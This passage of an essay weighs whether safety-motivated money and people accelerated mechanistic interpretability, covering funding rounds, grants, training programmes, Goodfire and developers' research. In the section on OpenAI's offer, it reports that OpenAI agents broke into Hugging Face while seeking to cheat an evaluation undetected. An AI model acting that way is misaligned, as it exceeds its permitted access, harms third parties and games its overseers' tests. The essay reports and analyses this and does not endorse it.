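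### Comparing the dates

| Technique | Work | Date | Main reason for the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Vig and colleagues | April 2020 | Gender bias |
| | Geiger and colleagues | April 2020 | Logic in language |
| | Meng and colleagues | February 2022 | How models store facts; partly safety-funded |
| | Redwood Research | November 2022 | Safety |
| Early predictions | nostalgebraist | August 2020 | Apparently curiosity |
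| | Geva and colleagues | December 2020 | How transformers work |
| Dictionary learning | Olshausen and Field | 1996 | Vision in the brain |
| | Arora and colleagues | 2018 | Word meanings |
| | Yun and colleagues | March 2021 | How transformers represent language |
| | Sharkey and colleagues | December 2022 | Safety |
| | Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | Safety |
| | Anthropic | October 2023 | Safety |

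Researchers without a safety motive used activation patching about two and a half years before Redwood did, and applied dictionary learning to a transformer 21 months before Sharkey's group did. Removing the safety community would therefore not have delayed the first use of either method. It could have delayed the first use of early predictions by a few months at most.

The later dates are less informative because the groups were reading one another. Meng and colleagues cite both Vig's work and Anthropic's 2021 paper on attention heads. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* describes the search for circuits as inspired by the *Distill* and Anthropic articles. Many university researchers took up that search after 2021, so their papers can't show what universities would have done without those articles. The clearest evidence comes from before about 2021, when language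 researchers had developed most of the tools but had rarely tried to trace how several components of a transformer work together.

Listing techniques that both sides reached also makes independent discovery look more common than it was, because the list leaves out techniques that only one side reached. No university group seems to have produced a counterpart to Anthropic's toy model of superposition before 2022, or to its cross-layer transcoders before 2025. Cost partly explains the lack of a counterpart to the transcoders, but not to the toy model.

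### Why the 2021 dictionary paper had less effect

Anthropic's October 2023 paper quickly led to many follow-ups. Saphra and Wiegreffe list 11 from 2024 alone, including papers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Nothing similar happened after Yun's paper, although researchers did not forget it. Saphra and Wiegreffe also list seven papers on sparse representations that language researchers published between 2018 and 2023. Yun's is not among them, which suggests that people working on such methods didn't see themselves as part of a common project.

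Access to models can't explain the difference, since anyone could download BERT in 2021 and Cunningham's group also used small public models. Speed is a more plausible explanation, because solving a separate problem for every vector is slow at large scale. But another group could have replaced that step with an autoencoder in 2021, since autoencoders were already an old technique.

Yun and colleagues offered weaker evidence about causes, since they showed which texts activated each dictionary entry but did not change an entry to see whether BERT's behaviour changed. Cunningham's group tested its features with activation patching. This probably made the later work more convincing but can't account for the whole difference, because researchers kept publishing studies of sparse autoencoders even though critics still complained in 2024 that many lacked proper causal tests.

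Both papers came with a website where readers could explore examples, so their presentation differed mainly in framing. Yun and colleagues offered a visualization tool to supplement probes. Most of their examples concerned grammar or the conventions of Wikipedia, which a linguist might find interesting without needing the tool. Anthropic presented its autoencoder as a way past the obstacle that had stopped it from interpreting neurons in language models. People who hoped to reverse-engineer a whole model had been stuck on the same problem, and a method that seemed to solve it gave them something to do next.

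The existing audience therefore looks like the most important difference, but ChatGPT launched between the two papers, so it is hard to be sure. A 2021-style paper on one of the new models might have attracted plenty of attention without that audience, so university researchers would probably have returned to dictionary learning within a few years. But by 2023 hundreds of people had read about superposition, and many of them had come to the subject through safety forums, training programmes and grants.

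## Who paid, who was trained and who wrote the papers

Anthropic raised $704 million in 2021 and 2022, mostly from people with ties to effective altruism or to research on AI risk. Charities with the same concerns spent far less on interpretability, but they funded students, independent researchers and university laboratories. It is hard to tell how many people took up interpretability because of this money, since nobody seems to have counted the field's researchers by motive.

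### Anthropic's first two funding rounds

Anthropic (2021) announced a first funding round of $124 million on 28 May 2021, to develop large AI systems that are "steerable, interpretable, and robust". FinSMEs (2021) named the lead investor as Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype and had funded research on AI risk for years. Other investors included Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and the main donor behind Open Philanthropy, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google.

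Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was one of effective altruism's largest donors, led Anthropic's second funding round. SiliconANGLE reported the round in *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (29 April 2022). Bankman-Fried's companies provided about $500 million of the $580 million. Anthropic again listed Tallinn among the investors and said it had around 40 staff.

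Anthropic's backers bought shares, so they could hope for a profit as well as safer AI. But the company had no product to sell, and none of the investors named in these reports was a conventional venture-capital firm. Its founders had helped build GPT-3 and could probably have raised some money elsewhere. Google invested about $300 million within a year of the second round, but by then the company was established.

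Anthropic has not published how much of the $704 million went to interpretability. Five of the core contributors to its 2022 paper on superposition worked there, about an eighth of a staff of 40, though the interpretability team may have been larger. The team's share of the spending was probably smaller than its share of the staff, because training large models is so expensive. The $704 million also paid for the models the team would later study, so it is a poor measure of interpretability funding.

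### What the charities paid for

In October 2021 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for research on making AI systems do what their designers intend. Anyone could apply for up to $1 million over as much as two years. Olah wrote the part of the call that Bergal and Beckstead (2021) published as *Interpretability*. He wanted researchers to reverse-engineer networks well enough for an auditor to find dangers that nobody had thought to test for.

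Applicants for Open Philanthropy's funding had to explain how a network's weights carry out an algorithm that people can understand, using methods that could also find algorithms nobody expected. Olah preferred a rigorous account of a small part of a network to a loose one of the whole. He suggested a distant goal of fully understanding one modern network. The closest so far was InceptionV1, which he judged to be about 30% reverse-engineered, counting by neurons. Professors who trained probes couldn't meet these conditions just by redescribing their work. Open Philanthropy was specifically trying to fund more of the *Distill* group's programme.

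Open Philanthropy's *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems* (2022) lists awards totaling $14,459,002, made in April 2022. Six of the 24 recipients worked on interpretability, including David Bau, Ruth Fong at Princeton and Roger Grosse at Toronto. An earlier version of the page gave a total of $15,700,072 and also listed Surya Ganguli, a theoretical neuroscientist at Stanford. Neither version gives individual amounts. If all 24 recipients received equal amounts, about $3.6 million went to interpretability.

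Bau had published *Network Dissection* in 2017, and Fong was at Oxford around the same time, studying how image classifiers work internally. So in the case of professors, the charity was partly choosing among people who already did this work. That fits Myers's finding that moving established scientists to a distant topic is expensive.

Several of the later grants also went to people with a track record in the subject. Open Philanthropy gave Bau's laboratory $562,128 in November 2022 and then another $1,095,017 (Open Philanthropy, 2024). It gave Harvard $1 million for Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas to study whether language models form internal models of the user and of themselves. It also gave $737,000 to a group led by Atticus Geiger for research, course materials and a mentoring scheme.

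The Long-Term Future Fund, which pools donations from people in effective altruism, made smaller grants, often to individuals. It spent $1.4 million in 2020 (Long-Term Future Fund, *May 2021*, 2021). That report and two later ones, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021) and *December 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, 2021), cover about $4.7 million between November 2020 and the end of 2021. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports $13.0 million in 327 grants over the next 16 months. Money then ran short, and *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports $6.3 million over 11 months. These totals include other AI safety work and work on other risks, such as engineered diseases, and the reports give no total for interpretability.

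The same donors turn up repeatedly. Tallinn gave the fund $675,000 in 2021 through another charity, and Open Philanthropy later matched other people's donations to it two to one, so adding up all these reports counts some money twice. A few rich people, out of concern about AI, provided much of Anthropic's early capital as well as many of the grants.

By 2025 the sums were larger. Coefficient Giving (2025) expected to spend about $40 million over five months on a new call for proposals in technical safety research. Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) divided the call into 21 research areas, several of them in interpretability. Open Philanthropy's favourites included using a model's internals for practical tasks, such as finding inputs that make the model misbehave.

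### Public, company and university money

The American government was paying for such research before the charities' 2021 call. DARPA, the defence department's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI from 2017 to 2021 to help users, including military ones, decide when to trust a system. Much of the resulting work explained individual outputs, but some examined networks' internal parts. The programme helped pay for *GAN Dissection*, the study of image generators by Bau's group.

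In May 2024 the National Science Foundation (NSF), a government agency that funds basic research, announced $9 million for the National Deep Inference Fabric. According to NSF, the project aims to let American researchers examine the internal computations of large models, which universities could not otherwise do. Northeastern University's *NSF funds groundbreaking research project led by Northeastern to ‘democratize’ artificial intelligence* (2024) reported that Bau leads it. His stated reason was scientific. Northeastern's *National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) to advance the science of AI* reports that he calls the strength of large networks one of the greatest mysteries in science. By late 2025 NSF had committed $6.2 million of the money, according to HigherGov, which tracks government spending.

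Some recent funding is hard to classify as safety-motivated or not. *Request for Proposals, AI Interpretability (2026)* (2026) describes a pilot programme at Schmidt Sciences, a charity that Eric Schmidt and his wife founded. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project for ways to detect and reduce deceptive behaviour in AI models. That is a safety aim, but Schmidt Sciences funds science more broadly, including astronomy and oceanography.

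| Date | Source of money | Amount | What it covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2020–December 2021 | Long-Term Future Fund | $4.7 million | All causes |
| May 2021 | Anthropic's investors | $124 million | The whole company |
| January 2022–April 2023 | Long-Term Future Fund | $13.0 million | All causes |
| April 2022 | Anthropic's investors | $580 million | The whole company |
| April 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $14.5 million | Several kinds of AI safety research |
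| November 2022 | Open Philanthropy | $0.6 million | Bau's laboratory |
| May 2023–March 2024 | Long-Term Future Fund | $6.3 million | All causes |
| May 2024 | National Science Foundation | $9 million | Shared access to large models |
| 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $1.1 million | Bau's laboratory |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy | About $40 million (planned) | 21 areas of AI safety |

The table makes the safety side look more dominant than it was. Google and Facebook paid some of the field's early researchers, and universities pay professors and support doctoral students whatever the topic. Nobody publishes these salaries as spending on interpretability, so there is no good total for non-safety funding.

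### Training newcomers

Charities may have had more influence on people who had not yet chosen a subject. MATS pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for about three months and pays them a stipend ($4,800 a month in summer 2023). According to MATS, it has supported more than 500 people since late 2021, and they have co-written over 160 papers with more than 7,800 citations.

Those figures cover all of AI safety. The best indication of interpretability's share is from the winter of 2023–24, when MATS found that 52% of participants' presentations featured it. *Big Picture AI Safety*, based on 17 interviews with safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, also lists mechanistic interpretability among the research directions that most excited them, though the sample was not representative.

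MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports that 215 of 382 participants in more recent cohorts (56%) had published at least once. The share rises to 73% without the latest three cohorts, who had had less time to publish.

In 2024 MATS also surveyed alumni of its first four programmes about what difference it had made. Seventy-two people replied, a response rate of 46%. About 68% had published research on AI alignment, most often as a post on the forum LessWrong, and 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. One respondent said the same of Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception.

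This is the most direct evidence that a safety programme produced research that would not otherwise exist, but it is weak. Alumni with successful careers are more likely to answer, and if none of those who didn't answer had published, the overall share would be 31% instead of 68%. The word "possibly" is also vague. When MATS later surveyed 123 alumni, it cautioned that such answers are subjective views of cause and effect, not controlled estimates.

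The stipend may not have been decisive, since 30% of the 2024 respondents would have come without one. More than 70% called mentorship the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of their fellow participants. If they were right, the programme's effect depended on there already being people in the field to learn from. But participants who wanted to stay for an extension in 2024 had to find funding, which MATS says generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. Thirty-six of the 50 applicants were accepted.

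### Counting papers and researchers

No good count of interpretability papers by motive seems to exist, and it would be hard to make one. Authors rarely explain in their papers why they care about the subject, and a grant acknowledgement reveals the funder's aim better than the researcher's. Affiliations are not much better evidence, because Google and Harvard each employ some researchers who are motivated by safety and some who aren't.

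Labels are also unreliable. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that many language researchers started calling their work "mechanistic interpretability" to show that they were taking part in the discussion. Students were keen on the subject, and funders were looking for people to support. Anyone searching for the phrase would count these researchers as new arrivals, although some had been doing similar work for years.

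*From Insights to Actions* (Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) provides the best count of interpretability research at universities. It covers every paper from the two main language-processing conferences, ACL and EMNLP, between 2018 and 2023. The number of papers in the interpretability and analysis tracks rose from 90 in 2020 to 160 in 2023, a 78% increase and the fastest growth among the tracks compared. The study defines interpretability broadly, including work that only tests a model's behaviour, so many of these papers are not mechanistic.

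Even so, the figures are evidence that interest was growing outside the safety community. The 90 papers from 2020 came out before Anthropic existed. The mechanistic community also added little to the later growth at these conferences, because it published mostly on forums until mid-2023 and then preferred general machine-learning conferences. Its ideas could still have drawn university researchers into the subject.

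To find out whether anyone used this research, Mosbach and colleagues added every paper that cited the conference papers or appeared in their references, for a total of 185,384. For 2023, a randomly chosen interpretability paper had a 57.1% chance of having more citations than a randomly chosen paper on machine translation. Most citations to interpretability papers came from papers on other subjects, though this result depends on software that guessed each paper's subject from its title and abstract. On two sets of papers with known subjects, the software was right about interpretability 78% and 88% of the time.

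Mosbach and colleagues also surveyed 138 people in language research, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Most respondents thought the past five years of progress in the field would have been slower, but not impossible, without findings from interpretability and analysis. People who worked on interpretability rated its effect lower than others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest this may be because specialists know what the average paper is like, while outsiders mostly see the famous ones.

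The survey's counterfactual question is about what interpretability did for language research. A survey about the effect of safety money would have to ask interpretability researchers what they would have worked on without it, and no one appears to have done this on any scale. The team also recruited volunteers through its own networks, social media and mailing lists. These respondents may have been unusually interested in interpretability, since 133 of the 138 considered it important.

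Workshop attendance and submissions would be another measure of the field, but there seem to be no consistent public figures for 2024 to 2026, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said in 2023 that it had been the largest language-processing workshop for several years. It still struggled to attract the mechanistic community, which set up its own workshops. The organisers of the 2024 workshop at ICML came from both communities and included Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger as well as Neel Nanda.

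### Whether the grants added anything

Suppose a charity supports ten people who each write one paper on interpretability. Without the money, five of them would have left research, three would have written papers on other parts of machine learning, and two would have written the same papers with other funding. The charity has added eight papers to interpretability and five to research as a whole, but someone counting acknowledgements would credit it with all ten.

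Although two of the papers didn't need the charity's money, it may let their authors spend another grant on an extra student, who would not appear in the charity's records. But a new researcher may take a job or a mentor's time that would have gone to someone equally good. The totals above therefore can't be converted into a number of extra researchers, though the dates of some grants give clues about what those grants changed.

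Bau's first grant from Open Philanthropy mostly supported work that was already under way. The charity's 2021 call listed how language models store facts among its questions of particular interest, and a study of this by Meng, Bau and colleagues appeared in February 2022. The group had probably chosen the question independently, since the study came out less than four months after the call. It also came out two months before the official date of the award, although the charity may have promised the money earlier. The grant could have paid for revisions and later work.

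Open Philanthropy later provided $116,072 for Sam Marks, who had trained as a mathematician, to work on mechanistic interpretability in Bau's laboratory. Without safety money, Bau would very likely still have run an interpretability laboratory, but perhaps a smaller one. The National Science Foundation's grant is not clear evidence of this, because two years of charitable support may have helped him win it.

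The case that safety funding made a difference is stronger for the sparse-autoencoder paper by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues. By 2024, the Long-Term Future Fund had supported Logan Smith, one of its authors, for two years at $40,000 every six months. The fund also paid Cunningham. The paper appeared in September 2023, after much of this support. One of Smith's stipends was officially for building language-model tools to help alignment researchers, but in effect the fund was backing Smith, who could move to a more promising idea. It's hard to see which university or company would have paid for this on similar terms.

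Yet the grants may have brought Cunningham's result forward by only a few weeks, since Anthropic published similar findings the following month. Zhang and colleagues also report that a senior safety researcher thought Anthropic's evidence was far more useful, because it was strong enough for others to build on. The grants may have mattered more for the researchers' careers, as Cunningham later joined Anthropic.

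Lisa Thiergart and Monte MacDiarmid received a $40,000 grant after their team had finished its main experiments on steering language models and published them on LessWrong, so the grant could not have caused the research. It paid for outside writers to help turn the posts into academic papers. This changed who was likely to read the work, but counting papers would wrongly credit the grant with new research.

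Money also went to university researchers. Longterm Wiki's *4-months stipend to apply mechanistic interpretability to a real-world application, hallucinations* lists a $60,000 grant from July 2024 to Javier Ferrando and Oscar Balcells Obeso. Ferrando was already studying how transformers process language, and Saphra and Wiegreffe place him among the language researchers inspired by the circuits programme. Ferrando and Balcells Obeso's paper on how models recognise names they know appeared that November. The grant may have influenced the choice of problem, but it did not bring Ferrando into interpretability.

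A sudden loss of funding could be more informative than any of these cases. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and with less money available, the Long-Term Future Fund became more selective. Excluding applications it rejected immediately, its acceptance rate fell from 50% in the period to April 2023 to 24% in the following 11 months. If interpretability had depended heavily on such grants, research might have slowed. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month as the bankruptcy, and interest in language models rose sharply, so the effects of the two events are nearly impossible to separate.

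By 2024 the fund thought its money mattered less in mechanistic interpretability. Zhang and colleagues reported that it would apply a stricter standard to the field because other organisations were now funding and hiring people to work on it. They attributed this outside interest partly to recent progress, including by the fund's own grantees. The fund's early grants may therefore have helped attract the money that made its later ones less necessary.

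A better test would compare what applicants did after being narrowly accepted or narrowly rejected. Both the fund and MATS have the records to do this. The fund turned down 513 of the 672 applications it seriously considered between May 2023 and March 2024, and about 2,200 people applied for about 120 places on MATS's summer 2026 programme. If those who were narrowly rejected went on to study interpretability anyway, the grants and training places added little. Neither organisation seems to have published such a comparison.

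## Whether companies and other sciences would have paid for it

Safety-motivated donors and investors would matter less to the history of interpretability if ordinary businesses had been about to pay for the same research. One reader who replied to Matthews in 2026 argued that companies would have done the research anyway because customers do not want a black box.

This argument works only if customers dislike opacity enough to pay for a remedy and choose mechanistic interpretability over something cheaper. Some company also has to begin the research years before it has anything to sell.

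### What customers ask for

The clearest demand for explanations comes from the law. American lenders have had to give specific reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, and Amodei's example of mortgage decisions relies on this kind of requirement. But a lender can usually find the reasons without examining the model's internals. Suppose an applicant needs a score of 600 and gets 560. If halving their debts would raise the score to 610, while a longer credit history would raise it only to 570, debt is the main reason for the refusal. Researchers at the University of Washington published more careful versions of this idea, LIME in 2016 and SHAP in 2017, which can explain a model's outputs without anyone knowing what its neurons do.

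Lenders can also choose a model simple enough to read. Their duty to explain decisions creates real demand for explanations, but it existed for some forty years before the circuits programme and led to a different kind of research. Language models may change this, because varying one input at a time is much harder with a long document than with a loan form. Even so, Amodei presented the legal obstacle in 2025 as a reason some industries weren't using AI, which is weaker evidence of demand than customers already paying for interpretability would be.

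More businesses want models that behave predictably. Goodfire's first funding announcement, *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box* (01net), cited a 2024 McKinsey survey in which 44% of business leaders reported at least one bad consequence from a model's unintended behaviour. Developers mostly deal with such problems by testing models, writing better instructions and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples).

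Eric Ho, Goodfire's chief executive, argued for looking inside models in the Sequoia Capital podcast interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*. He pointed out that fine-tuning can have strange side effects. In one experiment, a model trained on insecure code began praising dictators. But when the hosts asked about propaganda in Chinese models, Ho said that ordinary training could remove much of it fairly easily. One host, the investor Roelof Botha, observed that people benefited from medicines before they understood the chemistry. Ho replied that steam engines became safer and better once engineers understood thermodynamics, though he conceded that the engines had started the Industrial Revolution before then. His example suggests that customers will buy a technology long before anyone understands how it works, if it is useful enough.

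The Japanese company Rakuten wanted to stop its AI agents from passing on personal data. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that detect such data from a model's activations. The team trained the probes on synthetic data and then ran them on real data, where those that used sparse-autoencoder features did much better than the others. Goodfire reports that these probes cost 15 to 500 times less than having a language model judge the text, with comparable performance.

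Rakuten had good reason to want this, but it needed a detector, not an explanation of how its model works. Sparse autoencoders don't always improve such detectors. In the 2026 podcast *The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab*, Goodfire employees discussed cases where simple classifiers trained on raw activations did better. Astral Codex Ten reports that attempts to use sparse-autoencoder features for practical tasks such as lie detection generally failed to beat simpler methods. A company that only wanted to catch leaked addresses might well have used only ordinary probes, which language researchers already had.

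### Paying before the research works

A company that funds basic research also has to consider the wait, the risk of failure and the chance that rivals will copy the results. Let *V* be what success would be worth to the whole industry, *p* the chance of success, *k* the share of the value that the company keeps, *T* the wait in years and *d* the annual return it could get elsewhere. The research makes commercial sense if its cost *C* satisfies

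C < p · k · V / (1 + d)ᵀ

Suppose a research team costs $30 million in today's money, has a 10% chance of success and needs six years, and the company funding it would keep a quarter of the value it creates for the industry. If the company could earn 15% a year elsewhere, success would have to be worth about $2.8 billion to the industry to justify the investment. Once someone else has shown that the methods work, the chance of success might be 80% and the wait one year. The same team would then be worth funding if success were worth about $170 million. These numbers are invented, but they show how early funders can make research attractive to investors who would never have started it.

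Companies don't always calculate like this. Google paid for the early *Distill* work without a product in mind, though only for a small group. In 2025, Amodei was still urging Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into interpretability, and he told competitors to invest in it if they didn't want Anthropic to gain a commercial advantage. He would have had less reason to press them if customers were already pressing them.

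### Goodfire

Goodfire, founded in San Francisco in 2024, comes closest to a direct test of commercial demand. Ho and its chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, had worked together at a recruiting company, and its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, had founded the mechanistic interpretability team at DeepMind. Lightspeed Venture Partners led a $7 million round in 2024. Silicon Valley Daily's *Goodfire Lands $50 Million Series A* (2025) reported that Menlo Ventures led the next round, in 2025. B Capital led a $150 million round in February 2026.

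These lead investors are ordinary venture-capital firms, unlike the backers named in reports of Anthropic's first rounds. Anthropic put only $1 million into Goodfire's 2025 round. By then, investors who mainly wanted a return were willing to fund interpretability. Their investment shows that they expected paying customers, but not that any had paid yet, and Goodfire does not seem to have published its revenue.

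Goodfire's customers and partners want two different things. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* describes one line of the company's business as debugging and controlling models, and the other as extracting scientific knowledge from them. The company names Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute, a biology research centre, as partners, and reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations by using the model's internals during training. By September 2026 it was selling its product Silico in versions for language models, life sciences, and robotics and vision. But Ho acknowledged on the podcast that his team had not yet managed to edit a model precisely without unintended side effects. Such edits are among the things a customer with a misbehaving model would most want.

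Concern about safety also helped to motivate Goodfire. The company is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that commits a business to a public purpose as well as profit. Its 2024 announcement listed mitigating catastrophic risks among its aims, and Ho shares Amodei's view that interpretability is in a race with increasingly capable AI. Without people who worried about this, Goodfire might not have existed for the venture capitalists to fund.

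#### OpenAI's offer

A much larger potential buyer, OpenAI, appeared in 2026. In July, hundreds of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) says the agents were trying to find out how to cheat on an evaluation without getting caught. OpenAI's staff then struggled to understand why its AI had caused this and other security breaches. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reported that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times that summer.

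A senior OpenAI manager suggested buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, over four times its February valuation, according to IT之家's Chinese news report *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*. Goodfire's managers thought it might be worth more in the long run if it stayed independent and had several developers as customers. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

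OpenAI and Goodfire settled on a partnership. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four organisations that would assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticises the terms as vague and too favourable to OpenAI. Such terms are a serious problem for public oversight, but OpenAI's wanting the tool for its own use is, if anything, better evidence of demand.

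Political pressure also played a part. OpenAI had agreed to independent assessments under an accord with the White House, and in the week of the announcement California sued it over the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others. But even a company with no fear of human extinction would want to know why its product broke into someone else's computers. By the summer of 2026, commercial and legal self-interest would probably have been enough to fund a large interpretability team, although OpenAI could try to buy one only because such a team already existed.

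### Comparing the developers

If customer demand had been enough to fund mechanistic interpretability earlier, developers without a strong safety mission should also have invested in it. Comparing the main developers is a rough test of this, because they sell similar products and have had their own language models to study. The table gives examples of what they have published since 2023.

| Developer | Work on model internals | Main reason given |
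|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Sparse autoencoders for its open models Gemma 2 (2024) and Gemma 3 (2025) | Safety |
| OpenAI | Automatic descriptions of GPT-2's neurons (2023), a sparse autoencoder for GPT-4 (2024), features behind broad misbehaviour (2025) | Safety |
| Meta | A study of inactive neurons (2023), a tool for tracing information through a model (2024), detection of reasoning errors (2025) | Understanding models and improving their reasoning |
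| Alibaba | Features specific to one language (2025) | Control of multilingual models |
| DeepSeek | Early predictions from each layer of a new design (2026) | Better performance |
| xAI | Apparently nothing comparable | – |

Google DeepMind, where Neel Nanda leads the interpretability team, and OpenAI have done far more than the others. Google DeepMind released over 400 sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2 alone, partly to make safety research easier for people elsewhere. OpenAI continued its interpretability research after May 2024, when it disbanded the Superalignment team that had housed some of it. In 2025, OpenAI's interpretability team, led by Dan Mossing, found features that become active when training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it misbehave more generally. The people who continued the research at OpenAI still described it as safety work.

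Meta is the most informative comparison because it had plenty of money, its own large models and less interest in catastrophic risk. Elena Voita and colleagues found in 2023 that in some layers of a 66-billion-parameter Meta model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied set of texts. In 2025 another Meta group, including Nicola Cancedda, built graphs of the features active at each step of a model's reasoning. They trained a classifier to tell from the graph whether the step was correct, and could sometimes correct a mistake by changing a feature. This is mechanistic interpretability with an obvious commercial use, but it relied on transcoders and the kind of graph Anthropic had published that March.

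The Chinese examples also have practical aims. Alibaba's researchers found features that respond to a single language, and switching them off mainly damaged the model's ability in that language. DeepSeek used the logit lens, a free method from 2020, to check a design that lets a model look up common phrases instead of computing them. With this design, the predictions read from the early layers were closer to the model's final prediction, which suggested that the lookup reduced the computation needed in those layers. DeepSeek had a good engineering reason to examine the inside of its model, and an existing method was enough to do it.

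So developers without a safety mission did some of this work, usually to answer a particular question about performance, but none seems to have kept a large team on reverse-engineering for years. One person who answered the sceptical reader had the same impression. After a quick citation count, which they admitted was crude, they expected Anthropic and Google DeepMind to lead on almost any definition of interpretability, with OpenAI next and everyone else far behind.

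The comparison has weaknesses. Companies may keep their most useful results secret, which would make commercial work look rarer than it is. The comparison also covers only a few companies, so a few people can account for much of the difference between them. If McGrath and Nanda had joined Meta, the table might look different. Leaders who worry about AI don't necessarily invest in this work, either. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has warned for more than a decade that AI could be catastrophic. A company seems to need both researchers who want to do the work and leaders who will let them.

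### Knowledge as the product

Scientists have a stronger reason than most businesses to want an explanation. A bank can make money from an accurate model it doesn't understand, but a biologist learns little about what a stretch of DNA does from a model that only predicts the next letter. This demand appeared early. At the software company Salesforce in 2020, Jesse Vig, whose team introduced activation patching to language models, led a study of models trained on protein sequences. The study found that some attention heads connected amino acids far apart in the sequence but close together in the folded protein, and that others focused on the sites where proteins bind to other molecules. Vig's team didn't need money or methods from the safety community.

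Chess gave researchers a way to test whether a person can learn something new from a network. DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself the game by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. In "Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap", Lisa Schut, McGrath and colleagues (2023) looked for concepts that AlphaZero used and people didn't. They took positions in which it preferred one line of play to another. Let z⁺ₜ be the network's activations *t* moves into the line it preferred, and z⁻ₜ its activations at the same point in the weaker line. They searched for a direction v such that

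v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ at every step t

while keeping the sum of the absolute values of v's entries small, so that the direction would involve few neurons. In an invented example with two neurons, the activations are (0.8, 0.3) on the good line and (0.2, 0.3) on the bad one. The direction (1, 0) separates them and ignores the second neuron, which doesn't distinguish the lines.

Most directions found this way are useless to a chess player, so the team filtered them. It trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated each concept, and kept the concept only if that version then chose better moves in new positions of the same type. It also discarded concepts that activations from human games could account for. Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and tried new puzzles. All four did better on the new puzzles.

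The study had four players and no comparison group, so it can't show how much of their improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice. It also found directions without tracing how the weights compute them, so it explains less than a circuit does. But it is a good example of the research that might have developed without the safety community, because the researchers wanted to learn from the network and their method did not draw on superposition or sparse autoencoders.

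Biologists, by contrast, have gained a lot from sparse autoencoders. In 2024, Elana Simon and James Zou at Stanford applied them to a protein model and compared the features with properties listed in a protein database, such as binding sites. The features in a single layer matched up to 143 of these properties, compared with up to 15 for individual neurons. Features sometimes also picked out proteins that had a property the database was missing.

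Goodfire used a similar method on Evo 2, the Arc Institute's model of DNA. It first looked for features that matched things biologists had already labelled, such as the places where genes start. The unmatched features are more interesting but harder to judge, because only further experiments can show whether they represent undiscovered biology or just steps in the model's own arithmetic. In February 2026 Goodfire announced that it had studied a model built by the company Prima Mente and found a new class of markers for detecting Alzheimer's disease. It called this the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model, meaning a large model trained on broad data. If that is right, such work produced no major discovery in the natural sciences until 2026, although scientists had been interested in it since at least 2020.

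### When demand alone would have been enough

The companies and scientists now paying for interpretability did not have to create the field. Goodfire hired Cammarata, who had worked on the original circuits articles, and Lee Sharkey, whose group brought sparse autoencoders to the safety community's attention. Ho traces the field to the circuits work at OpenAI, and Goodfire says it would not exist without basic research. Goodfire's success is therefore good evidence that businesses can sustain interpretability, but much weaker evidence that they would have started it.

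But not all of Goodfire's staff got their start through safety funding. In 2020, Atticus Geiger, one of its researchers, was patching language models to study logic. Owen Lewis came from Google, where he had worked on coding agents. A company founded without the safety community could have hired people like them, as well as neuroscientists and language researchers. They could have started with probes, patching and the logit lens.

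The investment dates suggest when commercial funding might have arrived without safety-motivated work. Before ChatGPT, companies paid for individual studies, but it is hard to find one without a safety mission that would fund a long programme. Venture capitalists invested $7 million in Goodfire in 2024, after Anthropic had extracted features from a commercial model. They might have waited longer if nobody had shown that this was possible. By the summer of 2026, demand was strong enough that almost any plausible research team could get funding.

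Purely commercial research would therefore probably have begun in earnest between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic took a little over three years to get from its first paper on attention heads to circuit tracing. At the same pace, a commercial programme begun in 2024 would have reached circuit tracing in about 2027, and one begun in 2026 in about 2029, roughly two to four years later than Anthropic did. AI research assistants could have sped up the later programme. It could also have been slower, because customers satisfied with a good detector would have had little reason to keep paying for an explanation.

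These dates are based on the actual timing of the boom in language models, which safety-motivated people at OpenAI and Anthropic helped to cause. Without those people, both powerful language models and customers who wanted to understand them might have arrived later.

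## What safety motivation changed in aims and methods

A company whose model leaks personal data needs a way to catch the leaks, but it doesn't need to know how the model works. Researchers who worried about deceptive models wanted to rule out dangers that nobody had seen yet, which is much harder for an explanation to do.

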